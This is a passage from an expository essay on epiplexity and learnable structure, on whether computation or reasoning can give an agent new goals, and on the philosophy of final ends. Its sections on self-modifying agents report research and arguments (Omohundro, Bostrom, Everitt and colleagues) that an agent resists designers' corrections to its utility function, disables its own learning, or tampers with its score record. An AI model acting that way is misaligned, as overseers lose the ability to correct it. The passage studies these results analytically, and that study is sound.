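With a 128-bit seed, a million digits of output and an ε of one in a billion, nε is 0.001 bits and the time-bounded entropy is at least about 999,998 bits. The Shannon entropy is still 128 bits, since there are only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds. Running the generator has increased the time-bounded entropy by at least 999,872 bits, less a small constant. The epiplexity stays below a constant plus 0.001 bits, which is enough for little more than a program that treats all strings as equally likely.

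The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program saves t bits on some strings by giving each a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator produced them much more often than that, checking for them would distinguish its output from random strings. So the chance of saving t bits is at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε, and summing over t gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits. The epiplexity bound follows because the two quantities sum to at most n plus a constant.

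The theorem is about families of generators whose seeds can be arbitrarily long, so the figures for a single seed length are only illustrative. It also assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography depends on it. An observer with enough time could defeat the generator by trying every seed, but at a billion billion seeds per second, that would take about ten trillion years.

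An agent could use this generator to fill in a million-digit goal. The goal's algorithmic complexity would be little more than that of the generator and the seed, even though it would look like the result of a million coin tosses to anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. The goal would carry no information about a target unless the seed did.

Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. If secure one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then the epiplexity of some random strings grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. That logarithm is only about 20 for a string of a million digits. The evidence that computation can create large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

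### Three rules for a row of cells

One of these experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at each step. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible patterns, so each rule is a table of eight bits, and there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues started with rows of 64 cells and ran each rule for 48 steps. They trained language models of various sizes to predict the final row from the first, and estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens of final rows. (A token is the unit of data that a language model predicts.) The first row completely determines the final one, so the final one adds zero bits of Shannon entropy under every rule.

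| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. After 48 steps the row has shifted 48 places and is otherwise unchanged, so there is little to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models could not predict it at all. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can improve its predictions by learning to recognise them. The three generating programs differ only in their eight-bit tables, so these differences cannot be predicted from program length.

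The results depend heavily on the learner. A hand-written program could compute any of the final rows exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 table look-ups. An observer who could find and run that program would measure very little entropy or structure for any of the three rules. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one kind of network among the possible sources of error, and expect that such errors will usually be minor. For rule 30, however, changing the learner can change the measured entropy from maximal to almost none. The experiment therefore measures what networks of this kind learn when they must predict the final row directly.

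In another of their experiments, some models had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 in one go, while others could write out an intermediate row every four steps. With small computing budgets, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more of the patterns. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. More computing power can therefore reduce the amount of structure an observer needs, although Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data.

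A learner may also need methods that the program generating its data never used. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, while a reader has to work out the culprit from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with sequences of eight symbols. The generator only had to look up the chance of each symbol following another in a table. They hid part of this table from the model, which learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was hidden and part was visible, because the model then needed both methods. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator.

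### Whether the information enters through the choice of function

In a Substack post, Nottingham accepts that processing can make data easier to use but argues that information enters through the choice of processing function. Nottingham objects, for instance, to an example by Pimentel and Cotterell in which a function subtracts the true average from a set of numbers, making them more useful to a reasoner who does not know that average. The function contains the average, so whoever chose it supplied the missing information. The objection is clearly right about this case, and it also applies to networks that turn images or text into more useful features, since these networks learned to do so from large amounts of other data.

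The example of the encrypted message is less clear. Nottingham points out that someone who tries every possible decryption gets many pages of gibberish and needs to know the language to recognise the right one. But Xu and colleagues specify RSA encryption and assume that the public key is known. That key includes the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the message. They can check the primes by multiplying them together, without knowing the language. A general method for finding prime factors is short and works for every key, so choosing it reveals nothing about a particular message, and the reader mainly lacks the time to run it.

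The objection does not account for the fixed generator. Its designer writes it before anyone chooses the seed and uses the same program for every seed. Choosing the program can contribute at most about as many bits as the program is long, perhaps a few thousand, yet time-bounded entropy rises by almost a million. The limit is even lower for the cellular automata, since choosing one rule out of 256 contributes at most 8 bits. DeepMind's engineers did put knowledge into AlphaZero by choosing a good learning algorithm, but the algorithm's length limits how much.

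*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point that is more troublesome for claims of new structure. It considers a deterministic program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but if someone gives it the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. In that case, the model was only rediscovering something it could have been given directly. The same could happen with rule 54, since a learner given the code could run it.

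AlphaZero is different because it had the rules of chess from the start. Its learned knowledge still isn't redundant, because it can't search every possible game. A new player who had both the rules and AlphaZero's training program, but only a few minutes per move, couldn't run the program in time, so the finished network would still be useful to that player.

### AlphaZero's unchanged goal

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that now share the name epiplexity. The first is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable describing its environment. The second is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, and only this one can increase in a closed process. Finzi and colleagues did not measure this structure for AlphaZero, but they explain its network the same way they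 explain the cellular automata. A player with unlimited time needs only the rules and minimax, but one who can't search the whole game needs a large stock of learned patterns.

Finzi and colleagues measured a related effect in chess, using records of human games. They trained some models on each game's moves followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. The total Shannon information is the same in either order. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity, apparently because the model had to infer how the position could have arisen. After further training on 50,000 examples, the board-first models were significantly better than the moves-first models at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles. Epiplexity therefore tracked a useful kind of chess knowledge in this test, but the researchers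 stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

AlphaZero's evaluation of positions is new in the access sense. Before training, its program already determined which positions were winning, but AlphaZero couldn't tell which they were. After training, it could estimate this and act on the estimate. Its final goal did not change, because the scoring rule that defined winning was in the program from the start. A preference for controlling the centre of the board is instrumental, and AlphaZero would give up that control if it expected doing so to win the game.

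An engineer could make the learned estimates a final goal by building a second agent that seeks positions the network rates highly for their own sake. That agent might put off checkmate indefinitely to stay in a highly rated position. Long computation would have supplied most of the detail in its goal, but the engineer would have decided to treat the estimates as an end rather than a means.

### Goals defined by a long calculation

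A designer can also make a long calculation part of a final goal from the start. Indirect normativity, a term from Nick Bostrom, refers to attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano (2012) set out a version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without qualification, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

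In the proposal described in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function U is whatever the brain comes up with. This defines U more or less precisely without explaining how to calculate it in practice, much as "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)" defines a number. Nobody can write out that number, which has about 10³⁰ binary digits, but the phrase specifies it exactly.

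Suppose the calculation eventually finishes and reveals a detailed utility function that nobody could have predicted from the text. Whether the function is new depends on what we mean by "new".

The calculation adds no new content. It is deterministic and halts, so U's algorithmic complexity is at most that of the full definition plus a constant. The written instructions may be short, but the full definition also includes the brain model, which could be enormous. Most of the detail in U would probably come from that model, and so from the person whose brain it describes.

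The calculation also adds no information about the goal's target. If the target is what this person would conclude after centuries of reflection, the definition determines it completely from the start, provided the brain model is accurate. If the target is something else, such as what other people value, the calculation can use only the information about it already in the brain model and the simulated environment. Reflection might also lead the simulated person to values that match the target less well than their original ones.

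The calculation gives the agent new access to what its goal favours, and the gain could be enormous. Beforehand, the agent might be unable to tell whether U favoured curing a disease or preserving a forest. Afterwards, it could compare them directly. The calculation works out what the agent's own definition already implies, whereas an agent told to follow a letter in an envelope gets content from outside.

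In practice no agent could run the whole calculation, so it would have to act on estimates of U and revise them as it reasoned further. These revisions would not be goal drift, because the original goal was to maximise whatever U turned out to be, even if the agent's behaviour changed so much that an observer would think it had adopted a new final goal. A powerful agent might estimate U badly, since skill at gaining resources does not guarantee skill at predicting centuries of someone else's moral reflection. Its designers could not tell whether the estimates were any good by reading the definition of U.

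## Whether an agent would rewrite its own goals, and what happens when it errs

An agent that can rewrite its goal may have no reason to do so. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

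An agent considering a new goal still has its old one, so it uses the old goal to compare the futures with and without the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

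Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, only to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but that does not settle what an agent will do. An agent chooses whether to abandon a goal while it still has that goal. If it picks whichever action it expects to serve the goal best over the long run, it will usually keep the goal. An agent that considers only the immediate effects of its actions would not have this reason to keep it.

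### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, an agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses either the utility function it will have at the next step or its next policy, the rule that selects its actions. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a unit of utility one step away is worth 0.9 now, and the expected total can be at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

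The value of an action a is

Q(a) = E[u + γV],

where u is the utility of the current step and V is the value of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that calculate this differently.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
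- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it send a command that changes its utility function to one that gives 1 to everything. Suppose the agent plays one game per step and wins 60% of them, and that its original utility function gives 1 to a win and 0 to any other result. It can send the command along with a normal move, so the current game is unaffected. Afterwards it would value every move equally, and we can suppose that it loses every game.

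| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games, so it sees no difference between the options. The realistic agent sees that only the current game would still go well. The rewrite is worth 0.6 to all three by the original standard, so only the realistic agent judges it correctly.

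The hedonistic agent's new goal has almost no content, since a function that gives 1 to every outcome ranks no outcome above another. It is also debatable whether its final goal has changed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, discuss an agent that raises its score by tampering with its internal record of progress. They think its designers were mistaken about its final goal, which had always been a high number in that record. On this reading, the chess agent always wanted a high score, and winning was a means to it.

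Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof shows that, at each step, switching to a policy that would act worse in some situation that might arise has a lower value than keeping the present one, so an optimal agent would not switch. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, because the theorem only rules out changes that lower its expected utility.

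Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, including a bad one. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended it to learn its values by updating the function over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Armstrong's agent that chose between cakes and deaths had the same problem, because it judged its later actions by its present probabilities. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its game results. And it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is a lot to expect of a language-model agent that edits its own instructions.

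### When the present goal favours a change

A realistic agent will change its goal if the change serves the goal it has now. Bostrom lists several situations in which this could happen. Storing part of a utility function may take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Other agents may want it to have certain goals, and it may wish to please or frustrate them. They may also treat it better if they can see that its goals have changed. People make such changes too. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly value the child yet.

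Miller and colleagues examine the strategic cases. Suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates, and promises her a reward that lowers its utility by 3. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward would only lower its utility, so it would break the promise. If Alice foresees this, she does not cooperate, and the agent gets nothing. But if the agent first rewrites its utility function to penalize breaking promises extremely heavily, and Alice can verify the change, she cooperates. The agent then ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

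The agent could not get the same 7 by keeping its goal and behaving as the rewritten agent would, because Alice responds to the utility function she can see. Miller and colleagues therefore say that changing its goal can usually benefit an agent only if it cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. An agent that quickly became the most powerful in its environment would have little reason to make such changes.

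Bargaining offers similar advantages. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would find anything below $80 intolerable will probably get $80. Two such agents would get nothing. A commitment to honesty can also hurt an agent. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the surrounding fields if it is unsure. An agent that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the agent loses it half the time. If the agent might lie, the attacker stays unsure whatever it says and always raids the fields. If an agent loses 100 when its castle is destroyed and 10 when its fields are raided, the honest agent loses 50 on average and the other loses 10.

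A series of such changes can end very badly by the standard of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third agent, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their current goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a world without paperclips, even though neither change was goal drift (a change that an agent's earlier goal did not favour) by the standard of the goal just before it.

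When the agent first changed its goal, it could have protected itself by also adopting a rule to reject any later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal. But an ally would also want a guarantee, because a concession is of little use if the agent can erase it in its next rewrite.

In these cases, the new content comes mostly from the other agents. The paperclip maximiser's old goal implied only that some concession was worth making, and the agent learned what to concede by observing its ally. If the ally had wanted staples, the agent would have come to value staples. Miller and colleagues suggest that intense competition could extend this process until the surviving agents had nearly the same utility function, shaped by what helps them survive among their rivals.

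### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if they fall slightly short. An ε-optimiser is an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards, valued as of step t, can be as large as

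min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This is because a loss of δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent's first choice can allow any later loss for which γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε. The second term is the most an agent can lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
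| 41 | 0.68 | 7% |
| 61 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to these limits. Each version of the agent chooses between a good action, worth 1, and a bad one, worth 0, then hands over to the next version. With these numbers, the first 66 versions take the good action and every later version takes the bad one, so the agent achieves nothing from step 67 onwards. Measured from the start, this plan falls short of always taking the good action by 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance of 0.01.

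More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the error is again 0.1% of the maximum, total failure cannot happen until almost 690 steps have passed. If ε is zero, the loss is also zero. This is Everitt and colleagues' result for perfect optimisers, except that here it holds with probability one rather than in every possible case.

If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for the same values of ε and γ. This limit is higher than the imperfect optimiser's for the first 29 steps, but it never grows. The agent always acts optimally according to its slightly wrong utility function, so it rejects any successor that would do worse by that function. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about its environment and for one that discounts the future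 too steeply.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser will decay this way. Their agents can modify themselves without restriction, and nobody corrects them. The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves depends on how we apply the tolerance. A fixed program could be written to stop working at step 67, and its expected loss at the start would be just as small. The fixed agent does better only if it has to stay within ε of the best result at every step, not just the first. How much the decay matters depends on what the discounting is for. If near-term utility really is worth more, the total loss is at most ε. But if the designers added discounting only to make planning easier, the agent could fail at most of what they wanted.

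The bound limits how badly the agent can do by its original goal, but it does not determine what the agent will pursue instead. In the example with eight possible goals, suppose the agent must choose which of them its successor will pursue from step 67 onwards. At the start, all eight choices are within its tolerance, so its present goal does not determine the choice. The content of the successor's goal then comes from whatever does determine it, such as coin tosses or a list in the agent's own code. Someone else who influences the choice could supply all 3 bits, and the agent's original goal would give it almost no reason to object. The ignorant chess agent is open to the same influence because it is indifferent to every rewrite. Over many rewrites, such choices gradually erase information about the original goal, as copying errors do.

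### Edits that damage the ability to learn

An agent can also keep its goal while losing the ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that change how they learn, including the family of prediction rules they choose from. It measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family has a rule to match every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For example, the family of rules that label a number "yes" only if it is above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. It has rules to give a single number either label, but no rule that labels the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher "no". The family of lookup tables of any size has an unlimited VC dimension, because a table can match any labels.

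Greater capacity helps an agent fit the data it has, but makes a good fit weaker evidence that it will do well on new data. After learning from m examples, the agent's error exceeds that of the best rule in the family of rules it can learn by an amount on the order of √(K/m), ignoring smaller terms, where K is the family's capacity. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, this excess error is 0.1 times some constant. If the agent keeps expanding its capacity in proportion to its data, the excess never shrinks.

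Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model family it could reach through edits it would accept. They also show that an agent can lose this guarantee through changes that each look like an improvement. If its utility function rewards a better fit and gives even a slight bonus for capacity, the agent can approve one expansion after another until no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough for it to learn.

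The proposed remedy is to accept an edit only if it reduces errors on separate validation data by a set margin and the new rule belongs to a family whose capacity is below a cap fixed in advance. In a simulation, an agent that used both tests made a few early edits and then stopped, while agents without them kept expanding and did worse on new data. The theorem covers guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data, so an agent that loses its guarantee may still learn well from the data it encounters. But an agent meant to learn its values from people could keep the instruction to learn them and still make itself unable to follow it.

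### When the world-model changes

A problem can also arise without any error in judgment. A utility function assigns numbers to the states in an agent's model of the world, which de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the function may not assign numbers to the new states. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms in a classical model of physics. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it no longer knows how to evaluate its goal. Even an agent determined to preserve its goal may then not know what would count as preserving it.

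A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs may manipulate those inputs instead.

His own method translates each new state into a mixture of old ones and gives it the average utility of that mixture. He chooses the translation by looking for a pair of maps between the two models that let each simulate the other as accurately as possible. He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The method matches each end of the new corridor with the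 same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It treats the new middle square as an almost even mixture of the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

The result is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was both third from the left and second from the right. In a corridor of five squares, these descriptions fit different squares, and nothing in the old utility function favours either. De Blanc's translation gives a utility of 1 to the fourth square, which is second from the right, and about 0.5 to the third. If the two readings were equally likely to be intended, choosing between them would take 1 bit. De Blanc's rule supplies that bit, so if the designer installed the rule in advance, that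 bit was already in the starting program. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which people become aware of possibilities they had never considered. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 called reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the relative probabilities of events the person already knew about must stay the same:

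π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the person's probabilities before and after the discovery. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 60% and sunshine 40%, and then learns that there is such a thing as fog. If she gives fog 10%, the rule requires her to give rain 54% and sunshine 36%. The rule doesn't tell her to give fog 10%, so that number has to come from somewhere else. *Unforeseen Evidence* also describes more general rules for discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities. The original rule is still in use: *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies it to a principal, the party that designs a contract, whose list of possible types of partner can grow.

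To apply reverse Bayesianism, the agent also has to know which possibilities are old. In the corridor, every square of the new model might correspond to part of the old one, so the agent would first need something like de Blanc's translation.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) distinguishes between becoming aware of a new state and becoming aware of a new outcome. Fog is a new state, and if it only makes someone late for work, her old utility function already covers the result. Getting a mango is a new outcome if she has never heard of mangoes. If she prefers apples to pears, she can keep that preference and rank mangoes above apples, below pears, or in between. If these rankings are equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and she would need more information to decide how much risk to take for a mango.

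Those bits might come from tasting a mango, a friend's advice or a coin toss. If she has always valued sweetness for its own sake, her existing goal may already determine the answer once she knows how mangoes taste, and she has learned only a fact about mangoes. Otherwise, she gains a preference that her earlier goal neither contained nor ruled out.

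## Whether reasoning can give an agent a new final end

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person could acquire a new final end, their usual term for a final goal, by reasoning alone, without the help of an experience such as tasting a mango and liking it. David Hume denied it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In his view, we learn through reason what is true and what causes what, but neither kind of knowledge moves anyone who doesn't already care about the result. A man who learns that his drink is poisoned puts it down because he wants to live. Without that desire, or some other that his death would frustrate, the discovery would not change what he does. Hume thought that reasoning could redirect a desire, or remove one that rested on a mistake, but that it always started from a passion it had not produced.

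### What deliberation can do to a person's motives

Bernard Williams developed a more generous version of this view in his 1979 essay *Internal and external reasons*. He calls everything that already motivates a person her subjective motivational set, or S. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad. A person has an internal reason to do something only if a suitable element of S supports doing it. Elements that rest on false beliefs don't count. If a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he does.

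For Williams, deliberation starts from S but includes more than finding means. A person can work out how to fit two aims into one day, which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or what would make an evening entertaining. She can lose a desire by discovering that it depended on a false belief, or by imagining more concretely what satisfying it would be like. Williams says imagination can also create new desires.

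An external reason, by contrast, would apply to someone whatever S contained. Williams uses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army, as his male ancestors did, though he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that, unless the family are only expressing a wish or a reproach, their claim must mean roughly that Owen would come to want to join if he deliberated correctly, whatever he wanted at first. But he could only reach that desire by deliberating from something already in his S, and then the reason would be internal. A stirring speech from his family might move him, but it wouldn't show that he had been reasoning badly before.

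Williams accepts that thinking can give a person a new end, but he denies that reasoning could bring every rational agent to a given end, whatever motivations she started with.

The concession about imagination is large, but it leaves open where the content of a new desire comes from. Suppose a woman pictures life as a nurse and finds that she wants it. The picture may have engaged a concern for sick people that she always had, in which case she gained access to something already in S. If a chance association produced the desire, its content is new but arbitrary. If a novel or a persuasive friend shaped the picture, some of the content came from outside her.

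Williams also says that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces part of this vagueness to his belief that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. The vagueness makes his thesis harder to test, because if we count every imaginative change of heart as deliberation, almost any motive a person could acquire is within reach of her S, and the thesis excludes very little. Williams regards the vagueness as a merit. He thinks the people who accuse Owen of irrationality are the ones who need a precise boundary, because they have to say what mistake in reasoning he has made.

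### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) answers Hume and Williams by separating two doubts. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason by itself can tell us what to pursue. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason's conclusions could move anyone who lacked a suitable desire. She argues that motivational scepticism depends on content scepticism, so a sceptic has to establish content scepticism first. Paul Russell reconstructs and criticises her argument in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*.

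Korsgaard's argument relies on the fact that people can fail to respond even to ordinary reasons about means. Someone with a toothache may want it to stop, know that a dentist would stop it, and still not call one. Hume would have to conclude that this person doesn't want relief, or wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks the person may simply be irrational, perhaps because of rage, grief or illness. A reason must be able to motivate people insofar as they are rational, but it need not motivate everyone all the time. Owen's lack of interest in the army therefore doesn't prove that he has no reason to join. Korsgaard also replies that every rational being's S could contain a capacity to be moved by reason itself.

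On this account, an agent builds a new end from whatever principles reason supplies and a capacity it already had. If those principles are part of being rational, reflection makes them usable but doesn't add them.

Russell objects that Korsgaard can explain why a reason fails to move someone, by citing grief for example, but when it succeeds she says only that the person is rational. Korsgaard compares this to belief, where nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that a reason for action, unlike the conclusion of an argument, has to set a body in motion. Williams had considered a similar proposal, that a rational agent is generally disposed to do whatever he believes there is reason to do. He thought it only postponed the question, because we still need to know what an agent believes when he believes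 there is reason to do something.

Korsgaard's argument shows that a person's failure to be moved by a supposed reason is weak evidence that it isn't a reason. But the argument leaves open whether reason alone can supply any ends, which is the question that matters for goal content.

### Making a vague end specific

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls the general difficulty Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has not learned anything. Either way, it seems impossible to learn a final goal.

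One response is that most ends are too vague for the dilemma to apply. Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962, against a long tradition, that we deliberate about ends as well as means. David Wiggins pointed out in 1975 that when someone wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, the difficulty is usually to decide what would count as one, not to learn what would bring it about. Henry Richardson turned this into a detailed theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). For him, one end specifies another if anything that achieves the specific end also achieves the vague one, and the added detail is relevant to the vague end. A person chooses the specification that fits best with her other ends and beliefs.

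In the running example, an agent that holds only the first digit of its goal, 1, could specify the goal as 101 but not as 011, because a specification has to keep the content the agent already has. The last two digits of 101 have to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's other commitments, facts it has learned, or an arbitrary choice between specifications that fit equally well.

How new the result is therefore depends on how vague the old end was. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warm company more than money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, nearly all the content of his new end must have come from elsewhere. In Dickens's story, much of it comes from what the ghosts show him. Happiness is so vague an end that it rules out almost nothing, and Petersen notes that Aristotle already thought it a platitude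 to call happiness the chief good.

### Ends learned from experience

Elijah Millgram gives experience a larger role in *Practical Induction* (1997). He argues that people learn what is worth wanting in much the way they learn what the world is like, by generalising from cases. For example, a man who has never walked in the mountains goes with a friend, enjoys it, enjoys it again on another mountain, and concludes that mountain walking is worth doing. Millgram thinks we need this kind of learning because circumstances change, and an agent whose ends were all fixed in advance would have no way to discover that those ends no longer suited it.

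A follower of Hume would say that the walker wanted pleasure from the start and has found a new means to it. Millgram answers that pleasure is evidence that something is worth having, not the thing the person wants, just as someone can read a thermometer without wanting high readings. The two accounts predict different behaviour if a pill could give the walker the same pleasure at home. If he still goes walking, walking has become an end for him.

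The man's new end depends on both the mountains and how he responds to them. If his nervous system was always going to respond with pleasure to steep ground and long views, that response was part of his starting state, and the trip revealed it. He also needed a disposition to treat pleasure as evidence of value. Without it, he could have taken the same walks and felt the same pleasure without forming a new end.

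Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards a value they can't yet grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class in the hope of coming to love classical music. The student can't yet say what is good about it, because she is taking the class to find out. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that her partial sense of the value stands in for the fuller one she hopes to have.

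The philosopher Galen Strawson raised a dilemma much like Hume's about such cases. If the student's new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed herself, and if they don't, the change isn't her own work. Callard responds that the earlier values don't have to justify the later ones, because the student judges her present efforts by the standard of the person she is trying to become.

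This may explain why the student's effort is reasonable, but not where the content comes from, since her future self can't send her information. The content comes from the music, the teacher and other listeners. The student brings a rough description of what she is looking for, something like "whatever these people hear in this", and the hearing and memory she needs to look for it. If she had taken a jazz class with the same hope, she would have acquired a different end.

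### From "is" to "ought"

Hume also complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Later philosophers turned this complaint into the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is".

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior gave a counterexample to the claim that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this conclusion is an "ought" statement, we have derived an "ought" from an "is". If it isn't, we can combine it with the factual premise that tea-drinking is not common in England and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, again from purely factual premises.

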